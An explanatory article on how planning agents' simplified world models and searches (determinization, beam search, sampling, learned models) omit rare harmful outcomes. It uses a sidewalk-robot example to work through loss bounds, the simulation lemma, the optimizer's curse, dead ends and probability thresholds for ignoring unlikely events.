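# How simplified world models create safety blind spots in planning agents

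## How planning agents simplify their models of the world

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses among possible actions by predicting and comparing their results. Route finders, chess programs, warehouse robots and self-driving cars all plan this way, and so do some newer agents that run on language models. The predictions come from a world model, which is whatever the agent uses to work out what an action will lead to. It can be a set of rules written by an engineer, a neural network trained on recordings, or a language model that describes the next situation in words.

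Every world model leaves something out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) compares world models to the mathematical models used in weather forecasting, which capture only the aspects of the atmosphere that bear on the forecast. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) builds omission into its definition of a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, made with finite computing resources. These omissions are usually harmless. They become a safety problem when the missing thing is rare and harmful, and the agent would have acted differently had its planning included it.

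### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually write a planning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the cost (or reward) of each action, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. T(s,a,s') is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

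*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives a small example. A robot travels along a sidewalk beside a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Suppose also that the robot has a delivery to make at the far end, which going slowly would delay.

A plan, in the simplest sense, is a sequence of actions: go fast, go fast, turn left. It contains no instruction for a state that the planner did not foresee. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may reach. (When the agent cannot observe the whole state, the policy has to work from the history of what it has observed and done.) The usual aim is the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal, where "expected" means averaged over the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a single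 action the sum looks like this:

expected cost of a in s = C(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s') × V(s')

C(s,a) is the immediate cost of the action. V(s') is the expected cost of getting from s' to the goal if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Σ adds up one term for every state s' that the action can lead to. The best action is the one with the lowest total. An unlikely outcome can make up most of that total if the expected cost that follows is high enough, and a planner that deletes the outcome removes both its probability and its cost from the total.

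Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. In some problems an agent can avoid dead ends altogether, but in others, such as their example of climbing Mount Everest, every policy runs some risk of reaching one. If death on the mountain has infinite cost, every policy for climbing it has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare them. Kolobov and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to give failure a finite penalty, and the other is to maximize the probability of success first and use cost only to break ties.

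Replanning means making a new plan from the present state when something happens that the old plan did not foresee. It is the main reason that rough models are workable at all. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, describe the loop: find a partial plan quickly in a simplified model, carry it out until an unexpected state turns up, then plan again from there. This is a sensible arrangement as long as the unexpected state leaves the agent time and room to plan. In a dead end it achieves nothing. And for the sidewalk robot, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out, the replanning would take place in the street, which is a bad place to compute a new route. (They give a similar case of an autonomous car that misses its turn and replans in the middle of an intersection.)

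### Why planners simplify

Planning in full detail is difficult because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the planner's horizon, which is the number of steps it looks ahead. If a robot has four actions and each can turn out in three ways, there are 12 possible futures one step ahead, 144 two steps ahead, and about 62 billion ten steps ahead. Even a computer ten thousand times as fast would let this robot look fewer than four steps further.

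Many different futures pass through the same states, so a planner can store one value per state instead of listing every future. This only partly solves the problem, because the number of states also grows quickly. In *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) distinguish the "curse of history" (too many possible sequences of events) from the "curse of dimensionality" (too many states, because each new variable multiplies their number). Fifty yes-or-no facts about a street give about a million billion states. A robot that must act within a second or so cannot go through all the sequences or all the states, so it has to leave something out.

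### Four ways to leave things out

**Keep one outcome per action.** A *reduced model* keeps only some of the outcomes in the full model and rescales their probabilities so that they again add up to one. Determinization is the extreme case, in which each action has a single certain result. The most common rule is to keep the likeliest outcome and drop the rest, so what disappears is whatever has low probability, at any cost. The gain is large. The robot with four actions now has about a million ten-step futures in place of 62 billion, and very fast planners exist for worlds without uncertainty. Applied to the sidewalk, the rule gives this:

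| Speed | Slide, full model | Slide, reduced model | Stay on sidewalk, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

Slowing down cuts the risk of a slide to a fifth, but the reduced model leaves this out. In that model the two speeds differ only in time, so the robot goes fast. Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad a slide would be compared with the time saved, and the robot can no longer make that comparison.

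Another version of determinization keeps every possible outcome but drops the probabilities. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan), the planner that made determinization popular, turns each outcome into a separate action with a guaranteed result. The model then includes the slide, as an action that one might label "go fast and slide". But the planner can pick "go fast and stay on the sidewalk" instead, as if it could choose which outcome occurs, so the robot still goes fast.

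Many models fall between determinization and the full model. Pineda and Zilberstein describe them with two numbers: how many outcomes per action the model treats in full, and how many times per run the plan allows for any other outcome. Most-likely-outcome determinization sets the first number to one and the second to zero. Raising the second number to one would give the sidewalk robot a plan that allows for a single slide.

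**Beam search keeps only the best few branches.** At each step, it extends every partial plan it holds, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the best. With four actions, one outcome per action and room for ten partial plans, a ten-step search scores 340 candidates in all. The search discards branches because they score low, even if their outcomes are certain. It can therefore lose good plans whose benefits appear late. For example, a route for the robot that begins with a slow detour around a wet patch looks poor after one step, and the search may drop it before reaching the stretch where the detour would have helped.

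Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove that widening the beam does not guarantee that the search keeps the best plan when the score only adds up step-by-step ratings. For any fixed width, they can construct a problem in which the search discards the best plan at the first step. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often it happens in ordinary problems. It does show that the fault can lie entirely in the search, because the worlds in the proof contain no uncertainty and so no outcome is missing from the model.

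**A planner can also leave its model intact and simulate only a random sample of possible futures.** Each simulated future is called a rollout, and chance determines which futures are left out. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, compares this approach with exhaustive search in programs for the board game Go. With w moves available at each point, searching every move to depth d produces a tree of size w^d. A program that plays random games to the end follows a number of single paths, each only d moves long.

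Random choice has an advantage over a fixed rule because it excludes no outcome in advance. A slide with probability 0.1 will turn up in about one in ten simulated fast runs. With only ten runs, though, there is about a 35% chance that no slide appears, and the planner is then in the same position as the one that deleted the slide deliberately.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) analyzes a planner that tries each action a fixed number of times in a simulator, then does the same from every resulting state until it reaches its planning horizon. The paper proves that this planner chooses near-optimal actions however many states the world has, even though its search tree may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible paths. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. The number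 of samples needed for the guarantee also rises roughly with the square of the largest total reward or loss at stake, so a possible catastrophe makes the required tree much larger.

Practical planners usually take far fewer samples. Ye and colleagues fix a set of scenarios, each a sequence of random numbers that determines in advance how every uncertain event will turn out, and look for a policy that does well across all of them. They report that 500 scenarios can be enough for some very large problems, and their planner has driven a golf cart among pedestrians in real time. For the robot with four actions and three outcomes each, any ten-step sequence of actions can turn out in 59,049 ways, and 500 scenarios cover at most 500 of them. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the best-known method of this family, builds its tree by repeated simulation and spends most of its simulations on the branches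 that have scored well so far. It can therefore miss an outcome because the outcome was never sampled by chance or because the branch leading to it scored poorly early on.

**Learning a compressed model from data.** For many tasks, nobody can write down T(s,a,s'), so engineers train a neural network to predict what each action leads to. Some of these models predict the next camera image. Others predict a compressed representation of the next state, which takes less computation to search. *H-JEPA* (2026) learns from pixels and plans at several levels, with higher levels tracking slower-changing features over longer time spans.

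Learned models omit events mainly because those events are missing from the training data. If the sidewalk robot's training runs all took place on dry pavement, its model has no slides to reproduce. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults "may never appear in a static training corpus". Compression can remove more, because training keeps the detail that improves overall prediction, and an event that occurs once in ten thousand recordings has little effect on that. An engineer who determinizes a model by keeping one outcome per action can print a list of the deleted outcomes, but no such list exists for a learned model because nobody chose what to leave out.

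Real systems combine these methods. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes work since 2023 in which a language model predicts the next state and MCTS searches through the possibilities. The planner can then miss an outcome either because the language model never predicts it or because the search never reaches it.

Leaving things out of a world model can improve an agent's results as well as its speed. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict results only for actions likely to succeed in the present state. On tabletop robot tasks, using this partial model led to higher rewards than using a model that covered everything. A language model's predictions contain errors, so a search that uses fewer predictions takes in fewer errors. But in a block-stacking test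 in the same paper, with a perfect simulator and a limited search budget, mistakes about which actions to consider made the search fail badly, even though every prediction it used was correct.

### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a possible outcome that the planner's model omits or its search never examines, and that would change the best choice if the planner accounted for it. Most omissions are not blind spots because they leave the best choice unchanged. For example, if the robot slid with probability 0.1 at both speeds, a model without slides would underestimate the danger of the trip but still rank the two speeds correctly.

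Two other faults can put the same robot in the street. One is a wrong objective. If the designer forgot to penalize entering the street, the robot would go fast even with a full model that gives the slide the right probability. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein likewise distinguish harm from ignored outcomes from the misspecified rewards studied in earlier work. One can tell the cases apart by putting the missing outcome back into the model and planning again. If the robot now slows down, it had a blind spot. If it still goes fast, either the objective is wrong or going fast was the right choice.

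A model can also omit something nobody could have known, which may not be a fault. Pineda and Zilberstein distinguish reduced models, which deliberately ignore something, from models that are incomplete because information was missing. A pavement that gives way through some process unknown to science is a case of missing information, and it would be odd to blame the planner's simplifications for it. Learned models make this distinction harder to draw. Nobody chose to leave sliding out of the model of a robot trained on dry pavement. But this is still a blind spot, because anyone who has walked in the rain could have predicted sliding, and the engineers could have collected wet-weather data or added the outcome by hand. An omission is a blind spot if people could have known about it when they built the model, though they may reasonably disagree about this for rare failures of new machines.

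## How much an ignored outcome can cost: the mathematical bounds

The sidewalk robot's choice of speed comes down to a short calculation once the example has numbers. Suppose the trip takes 10 minutes at high speed and 15 at low speed, and a slide into the street costs a further C minutes. C converts everything that follows a slide (fetching the robot, repairing it, any harm to other people) into lost time. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein put the chance of a slide at 0.1 for high speed and 0.02 for low speed. If that chance applies once per trip, the expected times are:

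fast: 10 + 0.1C

slow: 15 + 0.02C

Going slowly is better exactly when 0.1C + 10 exceeds 0.02C + 15, that is, when C is above 62.5 minutes. An agent planning with a reduced model that leaves out slides picks the fast trip whatever C is.

| Cost of a slide (minutes) | Expected time, fast | Expected time, slow | Loss from ignoring slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 600 | 70 | 27 | 43 |
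| 10,000 | 1,010 | 215 | 795 |

The probability of a slide is the same in every row, so probability alone doesn't determine whether a planner may ignore it. Making slides rarer only raises the threshold. If both probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the slow trip would be better whenever a slide was worse than a delay of 6,250 minutes, a little over four days. A wrecked robot or an injured pedestrian could easily be worse than that.

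### From one step to a whole run

Most tasks take many steps, and a reduced model may drop outcomes at each of them. Let e be the largest total probability of the outcomes that the model drops at any one step, and let H be the number of steps. If the model drops a hundred outcomes at one step, each with probability 0.001, then e is at least 0.1. We can derive a limit on the loss from e in three stages.

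**The chance of leaving the model.** At each step, the real outcome is one that the model kept with probability at least 1−e. The run therefore stays inside the model for all H steps with probability at least (1−e)^H, and it leaves with probability at most 1−(1−e)^H. Call this last quantity d. While d is small it is close to e times H, so small risks add up almost one for one:

| e | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
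|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

**The error in predicting one policy.** Suppose the robot follows the same policy in the real world and in the reduced model. The model keeps the relative odds of the outcomes it retains, so we can pair each real run with a model run so that the two are identical with probability at least (1−e)^H. Identical runs have the same return, which is the total reward of a run (or its total cost with a minus sign). The returns of two different runs differ by at most R, the gap between the best and worst possible returns. The model's prediction of the policy's average return is therefore wrong by at most d × R.

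**The loss from choosing by the model.** Suppose policy A is really the best, but policy B looks best in the reduced model. The model can underrate A by at most d × R and overrate B by at most d × R. Since B looks at least as good as A in the model, B can be worse than A in reality by at most the sum of the two errors:

loss ≤ 2 × (1−(1−e)^H) × R

For the robot with C at 600 minutes, there is one risky step, e is 0.1, and the possible times run from 10 minutes (fast, no slide) to 615 (slow, with a slide), so R is 605. The bound is 121 minutes, while the true loss, from the table above, is 43.

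The doubling is necessary for models that are also wrong about the outcomes they keep, as learned models usually are. A model that only deletes outcomes and rescales the probabilities of the rest doesn't need it. Every policy then has the same chance, (1−e)^H, of a run with no deleted outcomes, and B does at least as well as A on average over those runs. B can do worse than A on average only in the remaining runs, so the loss is at most d × R.

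### Where the bound is reassuring and where it is empty

With e at 0.001, d reaches 63% over 1,000 steps. The doubled bound is then 126% of the range of possible returns, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 100%. Without the doubling, the bound is 63% of the range, which is hardly more useful. Under determinization, the bound becomes uninformative much sooner. If each action's most likely outcome has probability 0.9, then e is 0.1, and the doubled bound passes 100% at the seventh step.

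With e at 0.00001 and 100 steps, d is only 0.1% and the loss is at most 0.2% of the range. That is negligible for a delivery robot whose worst outcome is a late parcel. But if one possible outcome costs a million times what a normal delivery earns, the range is about a million deliveries' worth. The bound then allows an average loss per run equal to the earnings of about 2,000 deliveries, far more than the robot would lose by staying in the depot.

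So the bound rules out a large loss from dropped outcomes only when the probability of leaving the model over the whole run and the damage that can follow are both small. Designers can usually calculate the probability for a model they reduced by hand, but they often have to guess the damage.

The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible return after a run leaves the model. An agent that replans will often recover within a few steps, and whether it can recover strongly affects which outcomes are safe to ignore.

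### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the original result of this kind, which researchers call the simulation lemma. It shows how accurate a learning agent's model must be before the agent can rely on plans made in it. The lemma covers a model with N states, runs of T steps, and a largest possible return of G. If every transition probability and payoff in the model is within about (ε/(N × T × G))² of its true value, the model predicts the return of every policy to within ε.

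For 1,000 states, 100 steps and a permitted error of 10% of G, the required margin is about one in a trillion, ignoring a constant factor. It is this small partly because the lemma was an early result with a generous safety allowance.

In one step of the proof, Kearns and Singh in effect prune the model by setting aside every transition whose probability is at most some small number β. A run of T steps crosses one of these transitions with probability at most β × N × T, so such runs contribute at most β × N × T × G to the expected return. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and β at one in a million, that is 10% of G. The argument works only because G is finite. Kearns and Singh assume a fixed upper limit on rewards, which they say is necessary for results of this type. Their rewards are never negative, but the same mathematics covers losses if we add a constant to every reward. A catastrophic loss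 then makes G larger, and the possible error from setting rare transitions aside grows with it.

Later versions of the lemma measure the model's error by adding up the differences over all outcomes of an action, which is closer to the e used here. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in this form the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards still count. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this growth is partly an artifact of the usual proof. The proof counts a new share of misplaced probability at every step, and over many steps these shares add up to more than 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the part of the probability on which the model and the world still agree. Each step multiplies the overlap by at least 1−e, which gives the same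 (1−e)^H as above.

The two formulas give very different limits over long runs. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are correct, and e is 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the older formula allows an error of 500 out of a possible 1,000, and the new one allows 368. Over 10,000 steps, the older formula allows about 50,000, which is five times the total possible reward, while the new one allows 9,000.

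Lobel and Parr also prove that their formula gives the tightest possible bound without further assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it exactly. One state gives a reward at every step, and the other is effectively a dead end that never gives any. In one version of the world, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling into the dead end. A reduced model that deleted the fall would have the largest prediction error that the formula allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further gains have to come from training models differently, because further analysis cannot tighten the bound on the same gap.

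The two-state case shows how wrong a prediction can be, but it doesn't show how bad a decision can be, because the agent has no choices to make and so loses nothing by using a mistaken model. Lobel and Parr double the prediction error, as above, to get an upper limit on the loss from planning, but this doesn't provide an example where the loss reaches that limit.

### The chance that every sample misses

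A planner that samples futures is not designed to exclude any outcome, so its e is zero in principle. But in any given plan, its samples can all miss an event.

If an event has probability p, a single random sample misses it with probability 1−p. Independent samples multiply, so n of them all miss it with probability (1−p)^n:

| Probability of the event | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
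|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

A planner needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. That is 30 samples when p is 0.1 and 3 million when p is one in a million. Only samples that include the risky action count toward this total. A planner that divides 500 simulated futures equally among four first actions has 125 for each, and fewer for any particular action later in the plan.

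Suppose the robot slides with probability 0.001 at high speed and 0.0002 at low speed, and a slide adds 100,000 minutes to the trip. The expected trip time is then 110 minutes at high speed and 35 at low speed. If a planner samples the fast trip 100 times, about nine plans out of ten will include no slides, and the planner will estimate the fast trip at 10 minutes and choose it. Most of the remaining plans will include one slide, which makes the estimated probability 1 in 100, ten times the true value. These errors cancel when averaged over many plans, but that does not help a robot that acts on one plan at a time. Because samples can miss a rare event, guarantees for sampling planners, including the error bound that Ye and colleagues prove for DESPOT, hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

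### Why planners find the errors in their models

The analysis so far has ignored where a model's errors lie. Their location matters because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result rather than a random one, and a plan can have the best prediction either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible routes. Its model predicts the expected travel time correctly for 990 of them, all of which take at least 12 minutes. The other 10 cross a wet patch that the model omits, so it predicts 10 minutes for each when the true expected time is 70. An engineer who tests the model on random routes finds an error in one test out of a hundred on average, and has about a 90% chance of finding none in ten tests. Averaged over all the routes, the model is wrong by only 0.6 minutes. But the planner chooses the route with the shortest predicted time,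 so it always chooses a wet one, for which the prediction is wrong by 60 minutes.

Overestimates do not offset these errors. If the model overestimated ten other routes by 60 minutes each, its average error would be zero, but the planner would avoid those ten and still pick a wet one.

Ordinary noise is enough to cause the effect, even if no prediction is badly wrong. James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in decision analysis in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their illustration, in which three alternatives are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The alternative with the highest estimate looks worth 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such alternatives, which is still few for a planner, the figure rises to about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to some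 of the figures in their paper, confirms that the overestimate shrinks when the alternatives' true values differ. This happens because a clearly better option tends to get the highest estimate despite the noise.

The bounds above still hold despite the selection effect, because they use the largest error anywhere in the model. But nobody can measure the largest error of a learned model. Engineers measure its error on recorded data, and a planner leads the agent away from the situations in those data. For this case, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives another version of the simulation lemma, whose two terms are the learned model's error and the gap between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. A planner that searches harder can enlarge the second term without changing the first. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a related bound on the model's error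 for the candidates that a planner samples first, but the bound no longer applies directly once the planner has adjusted its search toward the candidates that scored well.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) measured this effect in the H-JEPA planner, which repeatedly adjusts a sequence of actions to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. Tests in 720 situations compared 0, 10, 30 and 90 rounds of adjustment. With more rounds, the predicted distance to the goal kept falling, but the model's optimism (how much better the predicted result was than the real one) nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, so most of the extra computation improved the predicted score rather than the real outcome. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that the errors involved are rare in the training data, so a low predicted error is weak evidence that a plan will work.

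*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners using the same learned models and found that all of them were too optimistic by nearly the same amount. With a planning horizon of 10 steps, the overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19. A planner that combined gradient-based search with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did, although plain gradient search was the most optimistic at horizons of 20 and 30 steps. Some optimism was expected because of how the model was trained to estimate long-term value. Every planner selected its plans by predicted return, so the comparison shows that the search method made little difference, but not how much of the shared optimism came from selection.

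### How well a competent agent must know rare outcomes

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea that an agent must know its world well to succeed reliably at many tasks. Its theorem supports this idea for common outcomes but not for rare ones, so a competent agent may still model rare outcomes poorly.

Their agent receives goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, take this action, then reach that state". The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the world's transition probabilities from those choices. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the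 estimate is at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For the sidewalk robot, one bet might be that at most k of 50 fast runs end in a slide, and the other that more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. When k is zero, a competent agent bets on more than k slides. As k rises, it eventually switches to the other bet, when k is near the typical number of slides, which is 5 in 50 if the probability of a slide is 0.1. The agent's policy therefore contains the probability, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

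Fifty runs correspond to a goal of depth 101. For an agent that reaches at least 90% of the best achievable success rate at that depth, the formula gives:

| True probability P | Largest error allowed | Error as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 104% |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 470% |

Once the allowed error exceeds P, an estimate of zero is within the limit. A competent robot must therefore assign some probability to sliding at high speed, but the theorem allows it to treat a slide at low speed as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that, for any agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon, there can be low-probability transitions that it "is not required to learn". Their estimation procedure also rounds sufficiently small probabilities down to zero. The theorem would rule out an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million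 transition only if an agent with the same success rate could handle goals with over two million subgoals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't observe the whole state. For agents that choose deterministically, it also gives an estimate from simpler goals, with a worst-case error that shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. One bet offers the agent a choice between a single occurrence of the event, with probability p, and n trials in a row without it, with probability (1−p)^n, the same sample-miss formula. If an optimal agent prefers the run of misses, the procedure estimates p as zero. This happens for probabilities below about 0.03 with 100 trials and below about 0.0007 with 10,000. More trials narrow this range, but no finite number eliminates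 it.

Neither result proves that capable agents are ignorant of rare events. An agent may know more than its choices reveal, and Richens and colleagues say that their method can underestimate what it knows. But the theorem does show that success on ordinary goals is poor evidence of what an agent knows about rare outcomes. Success here means the probability of reaching the goal, regardless of how much harm a failure does, so an event that ruins one run in a million lowers the success rate by the same amount whether it delays a parcel or kills someone.

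The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. This excludes dead ends, which are the outcomes a safety engineer would most want the agent to know about. The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals it must reach in one step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

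### What worst-case bounds leave open

The actual loss can be far below these upper bounds. With a 30-minute penalty for a slide, the bound for the sidewalk robot is 7 minutes, but the loss from ignoring slides is zero because going fast is the right choice anyway. If both speeds carried the same risk, the loss would stay at zero while the bound grew with C.

An error matters if it changes the agent's choice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, calls an error decision-critical if it alters something that bears on safety, such as which plan the agent selects or which plans it considers feasible. The survey stresses that whether an error is decision-critical depends on the task, the planner and the plans being compared, as well as on the model. The terms e and H in the bounds contain none of that information.

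The bounds also don't show how often the worst case occurs. Lobel and Parr use a two-state world to prove that deleting a dead end can make a prediction as wrong as the formula allows, but their example doesn't show how many real tasks resemble it. A bound of 63% of the range would hold whether a planner lost that much on every task or never lost anything. Telling these cases apart requires running planners on particular tasks and counting what goes wrong.

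## When an unlikely outcome can safely be ignored

Whether it is harmful to leave slides out of the sidewalk robot's model depends on how bad a slide would be. A designer would like to know which omissions are harmless before deploying the robot. Planning researchers have tried to determine this from the structure of the problem, in particular from what the agent can still do after the outcome occurs. Philosophers and risk analysts have mostly debated a simpler rule, which is to ignore any outcome that is improbable enough.

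### Dead ends and the climber

After a planner that relied on determinization and replanning won a 2004 competition in planning under uncertainty, Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, described the problems on which such a planner should do worse than one that reasons about probabilities. They called these problems "probabilistically interesting". The blogger treszkai, in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, puts their conditions into plain language:

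- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where two of these paths part, the agent has a choice of actions that affects which path it ends up on.
- The problem contains a dead end that the agent can avoid, though not trivially.

An agent can avoid a dead end if, in some state on the way to the goal, one action is more likely than another to lead to the dead end. Avoiding it is trivial if the riskier action has no chance of reaching the goal, because any planner that searches for a route to the goal will reject that action. The first two conditions ensure that the agent's choices matter, and the third ensures that some bad choices are permanent.

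Little and Thiébaux's example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If the climber goes down without it, there is a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling takes two steps (call, then use the ladder) and climbing down takes one. The right choice is obvious, but two of the three determinizations that treszkai describes get it wrong:

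| Model | Climb down alone | Call for help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60% chance of success | Certain success | Call |
| Most likely outcome only | Certain, 1 step | Certain, 2 steps | Climb |
| Each outcome a separate action, cost 1 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Climb |
| Each outcome a separate action, cost −log(probability) | Cost 0.51 | Cost 0 | Call |

The last model works because adding up −log(probability) along a path amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total is the one most likely to go exactly as planned. But treszkai notes that this model also fails on many other problems. Suppose one of three neighbors will answer the call, each equally likely, and each would bring a different ladder. Calling is still certain to work, but each particular way for it to work has a probability of only 1/3 and a total of 1.10, so the planner climbs. Meeting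 Little and Thiébaux's conditions therefore means only that the problem has a structure in which a determinization can fail badly, not that every determinization will fail.

Once a climber has fallen, no action leads to the goal, so replanning can't help, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing time. The missing outcome mattered only in the decision made on the roof.

In a variant of the story, a climber who slips ends up back on the roof, unhurt. Each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, so the climber is certain to get down eventually and needs 1.67 attempts on average, which is quicker than the two steps needed to call for help. The planner that deletes the 40% outcome still chooses to climb down, which is now the right choice.

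### When recovery makes an omission harmless

Treszkai's example of a harmless case is a version of blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks and sometimes drops one. The robot can always pick the block up again, so the problem has no dead ends.

A simplified planner can also safely ignore dead ends if every option carries the same risk of reaching one. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, call dead ends "unavoidable" when no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal, and they find such problems common wherever actions can fail or resources run out. Unavoidable dead ends don't necessarily meet the condition, because one policy may still be far more likely to succeed than another. Climbers on Mount Everest can't eliminate the risk of death, but if they ignore it they will make bad decisions about when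 to turn back. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal.

Determinization can also help find dead ends. If the agent can't reach the goal from a state even in a model where it picks the outcome of every action, it can't reach the goal from that state in the real world. This check takes much less computation than planning in the full model. Across 1,089 test problems, heuristic search (search guided by estimates of how promising each state is) solved 9% more with no information about dead ends and 12% more with dead-end detection. So a model too optimistic to use for choosing the climber's route can still help identify states the climber must not enter.

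The conditions leave an important safety gap because they concern only whether the agent reaches its goal. A robot that slides into the street, injures a pedestrian and then delivers its parcel has reached its goal. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists safety and lost opportunities alongside dead ends as problems with replanning.

We can cover these cases by adding costs. Suppose that action A looks cheaper than action B by an amount D when the planner ignores some outcome. The outcome has probability p under A and q under B, and its consequences cost R, including the cost of recovery and any harm to others. Ignoring it leads to the wrong choice only if

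(p − q) × R > D

For the sidewalk robot, D is 5 minutes and p − q is 0.08, which gives the earlier threshold of 62.5 minutes. The left side is small if the agent can easily undo the outcome, as in blocksworld. It is zero if both options carry the same risk, whatever R is. A large R also makes no difference if A is both safer and faster, for example because the shortest route is also the driest. A dead end can make R so large that even a small difference between p and q changes the answer.

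A designer needs to know p, q and R to apply this test, and anyone who knows them could have put the outcome in the model. The test is still useful because the designer can do the calculation once, with plenty of time, while the robot has to plan thousands of times in a hurry. But a designer with thousands of outcomes to check may want a rule that needs less information.

### The case for a probability threshold

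Applying a probability threshold requires only the probability of each outcome. Philosophers became interested in such thresholds because maximizing expected value can lead to very strange choices. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The game lasts exactly n flips with probability 1/2^n, so each possible length adds one dollar to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

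Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the game, proposed that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", as Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, recounts. Kosonen also reports the thresholds that several people have suggested. The table adds what the game is worth under each, and how many times one could repeat a risk exactly at the threshold before it became as likely as not to have happened:

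| Proposed by | Threshold | Value of the game | Repeats for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 | About 6,900 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 | About 100,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 | About 1.4 quadrillion |

Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk reasonable people usually ignore. Monton thinks the threshold can vary from person to person, within reason.

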